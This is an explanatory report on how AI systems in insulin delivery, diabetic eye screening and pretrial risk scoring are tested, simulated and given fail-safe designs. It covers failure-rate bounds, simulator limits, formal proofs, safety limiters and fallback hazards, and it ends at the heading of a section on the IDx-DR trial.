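# Testing, simulation and fail-safe design for AI in healthcare and criminal justice

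## What testing, simulation and fail-safe design can show

Hospitals, device makers, police forces and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets treatment, who is arrested and who is held in jail before trial. The software ranges from short formulas that add up points to large neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples. Makers and buyers of these systems rely on testing before use, checks in simulation and designs that limit the harm from a failure.

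In healthcare, a person with type 1 diabetes may wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, connected by software that adjusts the dose every few minutes, mostly without anyone checking. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, and too little can raise blood sugar until the person needs hospital care. In criminal justice, a judge must decide whether to send a newly arrested person home until trial or keep them in jail. In many American courts, the judge sees a risk score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

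The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk grows with both the frequency and the severity of harm, and a system counts as safe once its risk falls below the level that society will tolerate. Under this definition, a "guarantee" that either system is safe means that a given kind of failure happens no more often than a stated rate. It cannot mean that the system never does harm.

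The committee limited its study to physical harm and to what engineers knew at the end of 2024. An insulin overdose falls within that scope, but three weeks in jail because of a wrong score may leave a person physically unhurt. Somebody first has to decide whether lost liberty counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable to prevent a given amount of crime, because testing can't answer those questions.

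### The terms of a guarantee

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a hazard as a circumstance that carries an unacceptably high risk of harm. One hazard for the pump is a sensor that reads too high while the wearer sleeps, and one for the risk score is a records error that gives a defendant someone else's convictions. A failure occurs when the system does the wrong thing, and the failure rate is the share of cases that end in failure or the number of failures per hour of running.

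A specification is a written statement of what a system must do, and it provides the standard for judging whether the system has gone wrong. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they use it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation also depends on assumptions about the world outside the specification, which they regard as often the most error-prone part of the whole engineering effort. For example, a pump can pass verification and still hurt its wearer if the specification assumes an accurate sensor and the wearer rolls onto the sensor, making its readings inaccurate.

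Machine learning, which fits software to examples instead of writing out its rules, weakens verification in particular, because it leaves developers with very little to verify against. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Developers use learning to recognize a diseased retina, for example, because nobody can write down in pixels what one looks like.

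A system's operating conditions are the people, equipment, data and procedures that its makers intend it to work with. A test result applies to those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the reliability of ordinary software can only mean its reliability in a particular environment. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that permission for AI should cover one use and never a model in general. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex task correctly.

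Every guarantee limits how often failures happen only if the specification captures what matters and the operating conditions hold. Most of the trouble with AI in clinics and courts arises when one of these assumptions is wrong.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a hospital tries a system on n cases and finds no failure at all. How bad could the true failure rate still be?

Call that rate p. A single case passes with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent of one another and representative of the cases to come, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes such a clean run unlikely, so the useful value is the p at which it would happen only one time in twenty:

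(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

If a system has no failures in 300 test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. With 30,000 cases, the bound is 0.01%. For a hospital group that makes 100,000 such decisions a year, that means up to 1,000 failures a year could be consistent with the smaller test and up to ten with the larger one. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but these results cannot show whether it is. A single failure in 300 cases raises the bound only from 1% to about 1.6%.

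The sample size that matters for an error rate is often smaller than the total number of cases tested. Testers score a system by comparing its output with the ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. They usually report sensitivity (the share of true cases that the system flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged). A system can miss a disease only in patients who have it. If one in ten of 300 patients has the disease, the system has only 30 chances to miss it, and a test with no misses puts an upper bound of roughly 10% on the miss rate. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, even a test of 30,000 patients includes only 300 true cases, and finding no misses puts the bound at 1%.

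All of this assumes conditions that clinics and courts routinely violate, most obviously that the test cases resemble the cases in use. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. If one patient in a hundred belongs to a group absent from the test, and the system always fails on that group, then thirty thousand test cases without a failure would seem to prove a failure rate below 0.01%, when the real rate is at least 1%. The National Academies warn that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that coverage is hard even to define for images and other rich data.

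A lack of independence between test readings is harder to notice. Thirty thousand glucose readings may come from 300 people, with a hundred readings each. If the software goes wrong for someone's type of body, it goes wrong on all hundred of that person's readings, so the effective sample size is closer to 300.

Test results also depend on the quality of the reference answers. If these expose only half of the real failures, each case reveals a failure with probability p/2, and the bound doubles to 6/n. In medicine, reference answers often come from doctors who disagree with each other. In pretrial justice, some answers do not exist, because a detained person cannot miss a court date and no one can observe whether they would have appeared if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

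Finally, the count applies to only one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, that the damage from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that running the repaired program for a long time again seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Retraining changes far more of a model than a typical repair changes of a program. A developer who carries the old n over to the new version assumes that the change did no harm, when that still has to be shown.

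### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers recognized the limits of clean tests decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, uses the same formula for a clean run to calculate what it would take to confirm the reliability that aircraft need. In its example, the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

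They also ruled out two workarounds. One was to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from a real experiment, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take 340,000 years for one program, and tens or hundreds of thousands of years for the others.

The other was redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program, run on a million inputs, shared far more errors than independence allows. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same worry applies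 when a doctor acts as backup to an image-reading program, since a blurred photograph is hard for both.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by treating probability as a degree of belief. An observer who starts from complete ignorance and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving 1,000 more is one half, and the chance of surviving 9,000 more is one in ten. To give the program even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer must already have seen it run for a billion hours without failure. Reaching a stronger conclusion from the same evidence requires stronger initial beliefs, which must be justified separately.

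These limits on testing apply less to some systems in medicine and justice than the aviation figures suggest. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run quickly. If a program takes one input a month in service and a tenth of a second in the laboratory, 16 days of testing would be enough. A risk score seems to fit this exception, since a computer can score years of old cases in minutes. But they also note that the tester has to find out whether each answer was right. That may take a specialist's examination, or months of waiting to see whether a released defendant returns to court. The pump is a harder case because it makes a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year for each wearer. A bound of one failure in 10,000 decisions would still permit about ten failures per wearer per year.

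The targets differ too. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where people fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they explained that they had claimed only that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system. They objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical ceiling on what anyone can show. The learned systems at issue are nowhere near one error in a billion. The National Academies compare that requirement with a 97% score on a standard image-recognition test and conclude that machine learning alone cannot close the gap. An ordinary study can measure an error rate of a few per cent, so for diagnostic programs and risk scores it usually matters more whether the study's cases, reference answers and software match those in use than how many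 cases it tests.

### What prior evidence can add

Aircraft fly safely, so assurance must involve more than counting hours without failure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers also list the hazards, design each one out or reduce it, and assemble the evidence and reasoning into a structured argument called an assurance case. Suppose this work makes them 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault. A failure-free test then counts for more, because it only has to address the remaining 5% of doubt. After n hours without failure, they can expect about 10n more, whereas someone who knew only the test record would have even odds of another n.

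A new aircraft type doesn't need to be shown safe for its whole lifetime on the first day. Only a few planes fly at first, so confidence for the first 100,000 hours might be enough, and 10,000 hours of testing would support it. The first year's flying then supports confidence for the second year, and so on.

This answers the pessimists, but the 95% now has to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini had considered combining a good development record with a clean test, and they expected some improvement, but not a dramatic one. Their formula gives about a one-in-twelve chance that a method that has produced ten good products out of ten will produce a bad one next. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that the long and expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong, without anyone acting in bad faith. By contrast,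 Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he concedes that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

The reply has a more specific weakness for AI, because the 95% comes from understanding why the system works, and developers can train a model until it performs well without having that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems may not qualify for the tenfold credit. They prefer to trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, or guards, that engineers can fully understand. A cap on the hourly insulin dose is one such guard. It is much less clear what a guard on a risk score would check, because no simple rule separates a wrong score from a right one when the judge reads it.

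### Simulation and proof

A simulation replaces part of the world with a computer model. For instance, developers write equations for how a body absorbs sugar and insulin, connect the real dosing software to this virtual patient, and simulate thousands of days in an afternoon. They can include events that no ethics board would let them stage with people, such as a sensor that fails after a large meal.

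*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the failure rate of AI that controls physical machines. Testers draw many scenarios from a model of the system and its surroundings, and the share that end in an unsafe event estimates the failure rate in the simulated world. If the model differs from reality, the estimate will be wrong too, and the paper warns that it may understate the risk. Simulation therefore solves the problem of sample size, but its results depend on whether the virtual patients behave like real ones. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same trade-off in 2011. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but people now had to doubt the test equipment and the program that judges which answers are correct.

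A formal proof is a mathematical argument, often checked by a computer, that a program meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, a proof could establish that no glucose reading leads the program to command more than the maximum dose, whereas a test might try 30,000 readings. Where such a proof is available, it is stronger evidence for that one property than any amount of testing.

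Formal proof has a narrow reach, however. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain mistakes, though they thought better techniques would greatly reduce these. Their more fundamental concern is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Proving that a system never exceeds a maximum dose does not protect a child for whom that maximum is too high. Similarly, one could prove that an additional conviction never lowers a risk score, but not that a particular defendant will return to court, because that is a fact about the person rather than a property of the program. He et al. argue that complex AI in open environments cannot be proven safe in every scenario, and propose proving instead that its failure rate stays below a threshold. Such a proof would still need a trustworthy description of how often each scenario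 occurs.

### When the system fails

Neither tests nor proofs can rule out failure, so designers also plan for it. A fail-safe design detects a failure, hands over control, and then brings the system to a safe state, in which harm is limited. Railway signals are the classic example. When the circuit breaks, the signal turns red, the driver takes over and the train stops, so passengers are delayed but unhurt.

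A wrong but plausible output is much harder to detect than a sensor that has stopped sending data. AI developers try to build in abstention, which means that the program declines to answer when the system rates a case as too uncertain or too unlike its training data. The National Academies give the example of a diagnostic program, which should recognise that an X-ray showing a new disease is outside its competence. They also report that it is difficult to tell with existing methods whether the training data cover a new input well, and that novelty detectors rely on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. Detection, the first step of the fail-safe design, may therefore fail on the unfamiliar cases it is meant to catch.

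Handing a case over to a person works only if that person has enough time, skill and information to do better than the machine. People who work with a mostly reliable system tend to accept its output without enough independent checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Much medical AI nevertheless depends on a person to catch its errors. The National Academies describe programs for medical imaging and diagnosis that advise a human practitioner, who remains responsible for the patient. They find this generally inconsistent with practice in other safety-critical fields, where makers must demonstrate safety before deployment, without counting on human intervention. If the doctor is part of the safety mechanism, testing the program alone doesn't test the whole mechanism.

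Medicine and justice differ most from railways at the third step, because they often have no safe state equivalent to a stopped train. An insulin pump that stops delivering protects its wearer from an overdose for a while, but within hours the lack of insulin becomes dangerous. A preset dose is better, but it doesn't account for an unusual meal or a fever. A screening program that refers every uncertain case to a doctor is harmless only if the doctor has a free appointment. Otherwise some patients wait, and some of those miss treatment they needed.

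Fail-safe design is even harder in the courtroom, because neither detention nor release is a harmless default. People who are detained can lose their jobs, their homes or custody of their children, in addition to the time they spend in a cell. If released, they can miss a hearing or harm someone. When the software withdraws its score, the judge still has to choose between detention and release before the hearing ends.

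The fallback therefore needs testing as much as the system does. Suppose a program answers 80% of cases and gets 1% of those wrong, and passes the difficult 20% to hurried staff who get 10% wrong. The overall error rate is 2.8%, of which the fallback accounts for 2.0 percentage points. A developer who reports only the 1% describes performance on the easier cases alone. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly observe that adding a fire suppression system to a building also adds the hazard that the suppression system fails.

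### A ladder of evidence

Evidence about an AI system in medicine or justice comes in grades, and each grade tests assumptions that the one below it left alone.

1. Accuracy on stored data. Developers score the model on records they already hold, normally a portion that they kept out of training. This is cheap and quick. The records come from the same places and years as the training data, so distribution shift goes untested.
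2. External validation. Testers run the finished model on data from places or times that played no part in building it. A large drop in accuracy at this point is a warning that the model learned the habits of one hospital or one county.
3. Silent running, or shadow mode. The system works on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who decide. Now it has to cope with late laboratory results, missing fields and the current mix of patients or defendants. Nobody acts on the output, so nobody benefits or suffers from it either.
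4. A controlled trial with human outcomes. Some patients, wards or courtrooms get the system and comparable ones do not, preferably by lot. The researchers then count what happened to people: deaths, amputations, nights in jail, missed hearings. Automation bias, abstention and the fallback all enter the result, because the trial tests the whole arrangement.
5. Monitoring in use. After release, somebody keeps counting failures, watches for changes in the cases and in the software, and has the authority to withdraw the system.

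Monitoring is still needed after a trial. The 3/n bound applies to trials too, and a study with 300 people in the treatment group can easily miss a harm that affects one person in 200, because the chance that none of the 300 suffers it is more than one in five. The upper rungs also cost more, take longer and, in the case of a trial, expose people to a system that may be worse than what they had. These are reasons to climb the rungs in order, and they are also why many developers stop early. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that only 9.0% of the documents contained a forward-looking study of how the device performed after its release.

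## Automated insulin delivery: testing on simulated patients

Developers of automated insulin delivery systems test a dosing algorithm on simulated patients before it reaches a person. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Schmitzer, Strobel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as now the first step toward approval of a new system. The FDA has allowed such simulations to replace animal experiments since 2008, so engineers have had many years to compare the simulated patients with real ones.

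### The control loop

About every five minutes, the algorithm calculates a new insulin dose from the latest sensor readings and the record of recent doses. The pump delivers the dose under the skin, and later readings show its effect.

Glucose sensors show changes in blood glucose late because they sit in the fluid between the cells. In most of the studies that Kovatchev (2012) reviews in *Diabetes Technology*, glucose in that fluid trailed blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes. Insulin acts much more slowly. For their experiments in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024) used the recommended adult settings for Loop, an open-source dosing program that people set up for themselves. Those settings assume that a dose peaks after 75 minutes and works for six hours, during which the pump can't take the insulin back.

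The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin causes a low (a level under 70). Too little lets glucose rise, which in the short run can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. An algorithm that delivered no insulin would never cause a low, but it would kill its wearer. Researchers therefore report the share of the day that a wearer spends within, below and above the target range.

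Commercial automated insulin delivery systems use less AI than the common name "artificial pancreas" suggests, because engineers write the rules that set the dose. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems use two conventional methods. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control computes the dose from the gap between glucose and its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. Model-predictive control uses equations for the wearer's body to forecast glucose under various possible doses, and picks the dose with the best forecast.

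Learned controllers are still experimental. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries doses, receives a score for the resulting glucose level and adjusts itself to score higher. The network has to try bad doses to learn that they are bad, so researchers train it on simulated patients, and they usually test it on the same simulator.

### How the UVA/Padova simulator works

The standard simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Its core is a set of differential equations for how fast each quantity in the body changes. They model how carbohydrate leaves the gut and enters the blood as glucose, and how insulin passes from under the skin into the blood, where it makes muscle and fat take up glucose and the liver release less. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, a review of the devices, reports 13 equations, with 36 physiological parameters for each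 virtual patient.

A virtual patient is one set of values for those parameters. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains that the developers drew the sets at random from a joint distribution, which preserves the tendency of some values to occur together. They first produced 100 adults, then 100 children with higher insulin sensitivity (how strongly a given amount of insulin lowers glucose) and 100 adolescents with lower sensitivity. The virtual adults' insulin needs vary widely, from 21 to 98 units a day in figures that Cobelli (2022) presented.

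The simulator also models imperfect equipment. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) lists error models for three commercial glucose sensors and models of two commercial pumps, which deliver insulin in small separate steps. Kovatchev reports that simulating a day takes less than two seconds per patient, so simulating a day for all 300 patients takes less than ten minutes.

### What the FDA accepted in 2008

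In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing closed-loop control strategies. Three months later the first volunteers, in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova, tried a control system that its developers had designed entirely in simulation.

Once the FDA accepted the simulator, a team with a new dosing algorithm no longer had to test it on animals before testing it on people. The team still had to run human trials, and Kovatchev calls simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". He says simulation helps to rule out poor designs and test extreme situations, but good results on virtual patients don't guarantee good results in the body. The FDA's decision also did not approve any pump, and the virtual patients don't reproduce device failures such as a flat battery or a crashed phone app.

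Later papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", which makes it sound as if the approval covers their results. Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used an open-source Python version. Each study tested ten simulated adults, and Huang's also tested ten simulated children.

Some researchers dispute that simulation can replace animal testing. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that no simulation can include every disturbance of a real test, and that developers must still validate a controller in living animals first. However, tests in rats might not have caught the simulator's main errors, which showed up in people.

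### What the virtual patients lacked

One of those errors was that the simulator produced too few episodes of low glucose. *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reports that lows were much more frequent in closed-loop trials. The error was dangerous because a simulator with too few lows makes an aggressive algorithm look safe. The 2013 version made insulin act more strongly once glucose falls below a threshold, and added glucagon, the hormone the body uses to raise its own glucose.

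The 2008 and 2013 versions also kept each patient's insulin sensitivity constant over 24 hours. Their developers built them to reproduce a single meal, over which this hardly matters, but real people's sensitivity varies with the time of day. An early finding that sensitivity was lowest at breakfast was not statistically significant because so few people took part. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues went on to build a daily pattern into the simulator in *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity*, using data from twenty people who ate the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner.

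The 2017 version made this standard. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Visentin, Campos-Náñez and colleagues (2018) added insulin sensitivity that varies within the day, new models of sensor error, and the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose when the liver releases more of it. They claimed that the simulator was valid for a single day, whereas earlier versions were valid for a single meal.

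*Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* appeared years after the 2017 version but still used a commercial release without any daily variation, and it acknowledges that this could limit what its multi-meal simulations meant. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in the newer version too, including rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein. Both gaps matter at home, where people exercise and eat meals high in fat and protein.

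### A controller that passes and then under-doses

Suppose a developer tests a controller on a simulator that leaves out the dawn rise in glucose. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The virtual patient needs a background dose of 1 unit an hour, and one extra unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. For safety, the developer limits the controller to 20% above the background dose overnight. In the simulator, glucose stays near 110 mg/dL all night and the controller never reaches the limit.

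A real patient then wears the pump. From four in the morning, the patient's liver releases enough extra glucose to raise blood glucose by 30 mg/dL an hour. Cancelling that rise would take 0.6 extra units of insulin an hour, but the limit allows only 0.2, which reduces the rise by 10 mg/dL an hour. Glucose therefore climbs by 20 mg/dL an hour and reaches 190 mg/dL by eight o'clock.

Breakfast makes the problem worse. The patient takes the usual 6 units, which should offset a rise of 300 mg/dL. If insulin sensitivity is 30% lower in the morning, the dose offsets only 210 mg/dL, and glucose peaks somewhere near 280 mg/dL every day. If the developer responds by making the controller more aggressive at all hours, the same patient's glucose may fall too low in the afternoon.

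The developer could have run the original test for 100 nights on each of 300 virtual patients. This would have taken less than 17 hours of computing and produced 30,000 nights without a failure, putting the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.01% per night. That bound is correct for the simulated patients, but the system fails every morning for the real patient.

In general, the error in a simulated estimate has two parts:

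estimated rate − real rate = sampling error + model error

Sampling error comes from simulating only some of the possible days, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of days simulated. If 10% of independent simulated days go wrong, a run of 300 days estimates that figure with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and a run of 30,000 days with about 0.17. Model error is the difference between the simulated failure rate and the real one, and simulating more days doesn't change it. Reducing it takes data from people, and the twenty volunteers who ate the same meal three times provided data that improved this simulator.

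Developers can guard against the model errors they anticipate. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* varied simulated patients' insulin sensitivity from day to day, mostly within 40% either way, then ran a harder test that also shifted each patient's sensitivity by up to 30%, so that the doctor's settings would be wrong from the start. A controller that passes such a test has some margin for error, but only in the factors the developer thought to vary.

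### Judging whether a simulator is good enough

In November 2023 the FDA issued guidance on how device makers should justify their computer models, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. Makers assess a model for a particular use, so they first state the question it will help answer and its exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. They then assess the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and on how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence has to be that the code solves its equations correctly and that the results agree with measurements from conditions close to the intended use. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, see a wider move among regulators toward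 this kind of risk-based assessment.

On this approach, the same simulator can be credible for one purpose and not for another. The decision to try an algorithm for a first night in hospital may depend a good deal on simulation, but with a nurse at the bedside a mistake is recoverable. If a team instead offers simulation as the main evidence that people can sleep with the pump at home, a mistake could be fatal, and the simulator would have to model exercise, illness and forgotten meals accurately. Balmus and colleagues note that simulated trials leave out failures to follow the treatment and errors in dosing.

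The choice of virtual patients can change the result considerably. Schmitzer and colleagues rewrote AndroidAPS, another program that people set up for themselves, to run in the simulator. The rewritten code passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time, but they point out that such tests can't show whether the whole algorithm is safe when it is connected to a body. They then tested it on a two-day meal plan from an earlier study. Median time in range was 82.45%, compared with 92.59% in the earlier study. They attribute the difference to a different set of virtual patients and to some settings they could not match. A gap of about ten percentage points between two simulations of the same algorithm on the same meals is a reason to be wary of small improvements in simulated results.

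### Learned models inside the loop

Testing a learned component on recorded data can also mislead, because the more accurate forecaster can lead to worse glucose control. Lee and colleagues compared two programs that forecast glucose, a neural network and the rule-based forecaster from Loop. On recorded days from virtual patients, who took insulin by the standard formula, the network's typical error at 30 minutes was 11.57 mg/dL, against 18.46 for Loop's forecaster. They then used each forecaster to choose mealtime doses for ten virtual adults. The adults spent 77.14% of the time in range with the network and 86.20% with Loop's forecaster, and the network also caused more lows.

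This happened because people take insulin with meals and in proportion to them, so the records rarely show one without the other and the network could not separate their effects. When the researchers gave it only a meal or only a dose, it tended to underestimate the effect or even get its direction wrong. A controller has to compare possible doses for a meal, including ones nobody would normally take with it. The network's error at four hours was 62.83 mg/dL for such unfamiliar combinations and 22.73 mg/dL for familiar ones. Lee and colleagues still expect learned forecasters to outperform rules eventually, with better training and selection. Their experiment was also a simulation, but they found the same link between meals and insulin in a standard set of real patient data.

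A formal proof might do better than tests. The usual method for a neural network in a control loop is reachability analysis, which takes a range of starting glucose levels instead of a single one and computes a range that is certain to contain every level that could follow. It repeats this step by step. If the computed ranges never include a dangerous level, no permitted starting level leads to one.

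In a toy example, a network adds no insulin when glucose is at or below 110 mg/dL. Above that, it adds 0.01 units every half hour for each mg/dL of excess. Each unit is assumed to lower glucose by 50 mg/dL within the half hour (real insulin is slower), and food, movement and everything else shift it by at most 10 in either direction. The wearer starts between 100 and 120. At 100, the network adds no insulin, and glucose could fall to 90. At 120, it adds 0.1 units, which lowers glucose by 5, so the highest possible level is 125. After half an hour, every possible wearer is therefore between 90 and 125. The range is 80 to 127.5 after an hour and 70 to 128.75 after 90 minutes, and its lower end reaches 60 after two hours. The analysis proves that nobody falls below 70 in the first 90 minutes, but it can't prove this for two hours.

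But this result depends on the assumed values of 50 and 10. The proof does not apply to a wearer whose glucose falls by 30 mg/dL in half an hour during a run. If the designer widens the assumptions to include the run, the lower end of the range falls to 70 after half an hour and 40 after an hour, and the result can no longer be proved. Better equations for the body help, but if they come from a simulator that omits the dawn rise in glucose, the proof will omit it too. The proof also assumes that the sensor is accurate and that the pump runs the same network the designer analysed.

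### A limiter around a learned controller

Huang and colleagues added a safety limiter to a learned controller. A neural network proposes a dose, and a second network, trained on data from the first one's doses, forecasts the resulting glucose. The system runs 30 such forecasts, each covering 30 minutes with a different sequence of doses, and discards any that enter a danger zone. It then delivers the first dose of the best-scoring sequence that remains. If every forecast enters the danger zone, a hand-written rule scales the proposed dose up or down according to the current glucose and its trend, with an extra reduction of 20% in the late evening and 40% after midnight. The rule delivers no insulin when glucose is below 54 mg/dL.

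Huang and colleagues tested the limiter on ten virtual adults. With it, the adults' glucose was in range 72.51% of the time, compared with 69.97% for the learned controller alone and 69.85% for standard dosing, which, unlike the learned controller, had advance notice of each meal. The adults spent more time below range with the limiter (1.52%) than with standard dosing (0.86%), and severe lows were about equal at 0.1%. In ten virtual children, the limited controller did worse than standard dosing. The researchers attribute this mainly to children's more complex physiology, which the model failed to capture.

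The design has weaknesses that better average results would not fix. The paper gives the limiter's lower threshold, the most important number in a safety device, as 54 mg/dL in some passages and 70 in another. The forecasts end after 30 minutes, well before Loop assumes a dose peaks, so a dose can pass the check and cause low blood sugar an hour later. Lee and colleagues used four-hour forecasts for this reason, and warn that shorter ones can lead to too much insulin. The limiter also relies on a learned forecaster to predict the effects of doses that may be unlike any in its training data, and Lee's network did worst on such doses.

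The limiter starts only once the forecaster's error has dropped below 15 mg/dL, so it doesn't check the earliest and worst doses of the training period. This does no harm in a simulator, but training took 400,000 five-minute steps, or nearly four years, for each virtual patient, and nobody would put a real child through that. A simple cap on insulin protects against fewer dangers but doesn't need an accurate forecast.

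### How the fallbacks can cause harm

Pumps also have fallbacks, such as suspending insulin when the algorithm predicts low blood sugar. If the sensor reads too low, though, the pump withholds insulin that the wearer needs, and a long or repeated suspension can lead to ketoacidosis. Suspension may also come too late to prevent low blood sugar, because insulin from the last few hours keeps working.

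If the sensor stops sending data, the pump can return to a preset background dose. The algorithm may have been delivering much less than that dose because the wearer had been exercising, or much more because of an infection. The switch cancels this adjustment while no readings are coming in to show the effect. The preset dose can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because a good algorithm corrects for it until the sensor fails.

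Alarms rely on the wearer to respond, and the wearer may be asleep or a young child. Many people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel the warning symptoms of low blood glucose, so the alarm may be their only warning. But an alarm set to catch every low will also give many false alarms, and people who are woken several nights in a row turn the volume down. Handing control of dosing to the wearer can also cause problems. One reason people choose do-it-yourself systems, according to Schmitzer and colleagues, is annoyance with a commercial pump that required them to switch to manual mode on sick days, when dosing is hardest.

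Simulation is well suited to testing how automated insulin delivery handles some faults. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes virtual trials of sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and lost connections, which are rare in a clinic and which researchers would not impose on a volunteer for long. These simulations can show how a preset dose affects glucose when the sensor fails after a large meal. Testing whether the wearer wakes up and responds correctly requires a trial with people.

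### Trials and recalls

The first controller designed in simulation worked in people. *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues, 2010) compared it with ordinary pump treatment in adults in a clinic. With the controller, episodes of low blood sugar at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night between 70 and 140 mg/dL rose from 64% to 78%. The median virtual patient in Schmitzer's simulation spent more of the night in that band, 97.66%, but the two studies used different algorithms and different meals, so the gap does not measure the simulator's error.

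Commercial systems have since gone through randomised trials at home. A six-month trial published in 2019 tested Control-IQ, the dosing software in pumps from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care. Users spent more time in the target glucose range, and less time below it, than people who had a sensor and a pump without the automation. The trial provides much stronger evidence that these systems improve glucose control than any simulation could, but it provides less evidence about rare faults.

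Some of those faults surfaced after release. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app that works with its pump because the app could repeatedly crash and restart, draining the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. This would put the wearer at risk of ketoacidosis even if the dosing algorithm were perfect. In November 2025 Abbott, which makes glucose sensors, warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave readings that were too low. A controller connected to such a sensor would reduce or suspend the dose, as designed. The simulator models the sensor errors typical of a given product, but a manufacturing fault can push a whole batch's readings in the same direction for days.

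## Diabetic eye screening: a trial with targets fixed in advance

Years of high blood sugar damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can go unnoticed until it threatens sight, and treatment works best early. Guidelines therefore recommend regular eye exams for people with diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients keep to the schedule.

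AI screening moves the eye exam to a primary care clinic that patients already visit. Staff photograph both retinas, and software reports within minutes whether it finds disease, without a specialist reading the photographs. Patients go on to an eye specialist if the software finds disease or the photographs are too poor to use. Everyone else returns for the next routine screening, so any disease the software misses will probably go unnoticed for a year.

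In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to diagnose a disease without a clinician also interpreting the image.

### The IDx-DR trial

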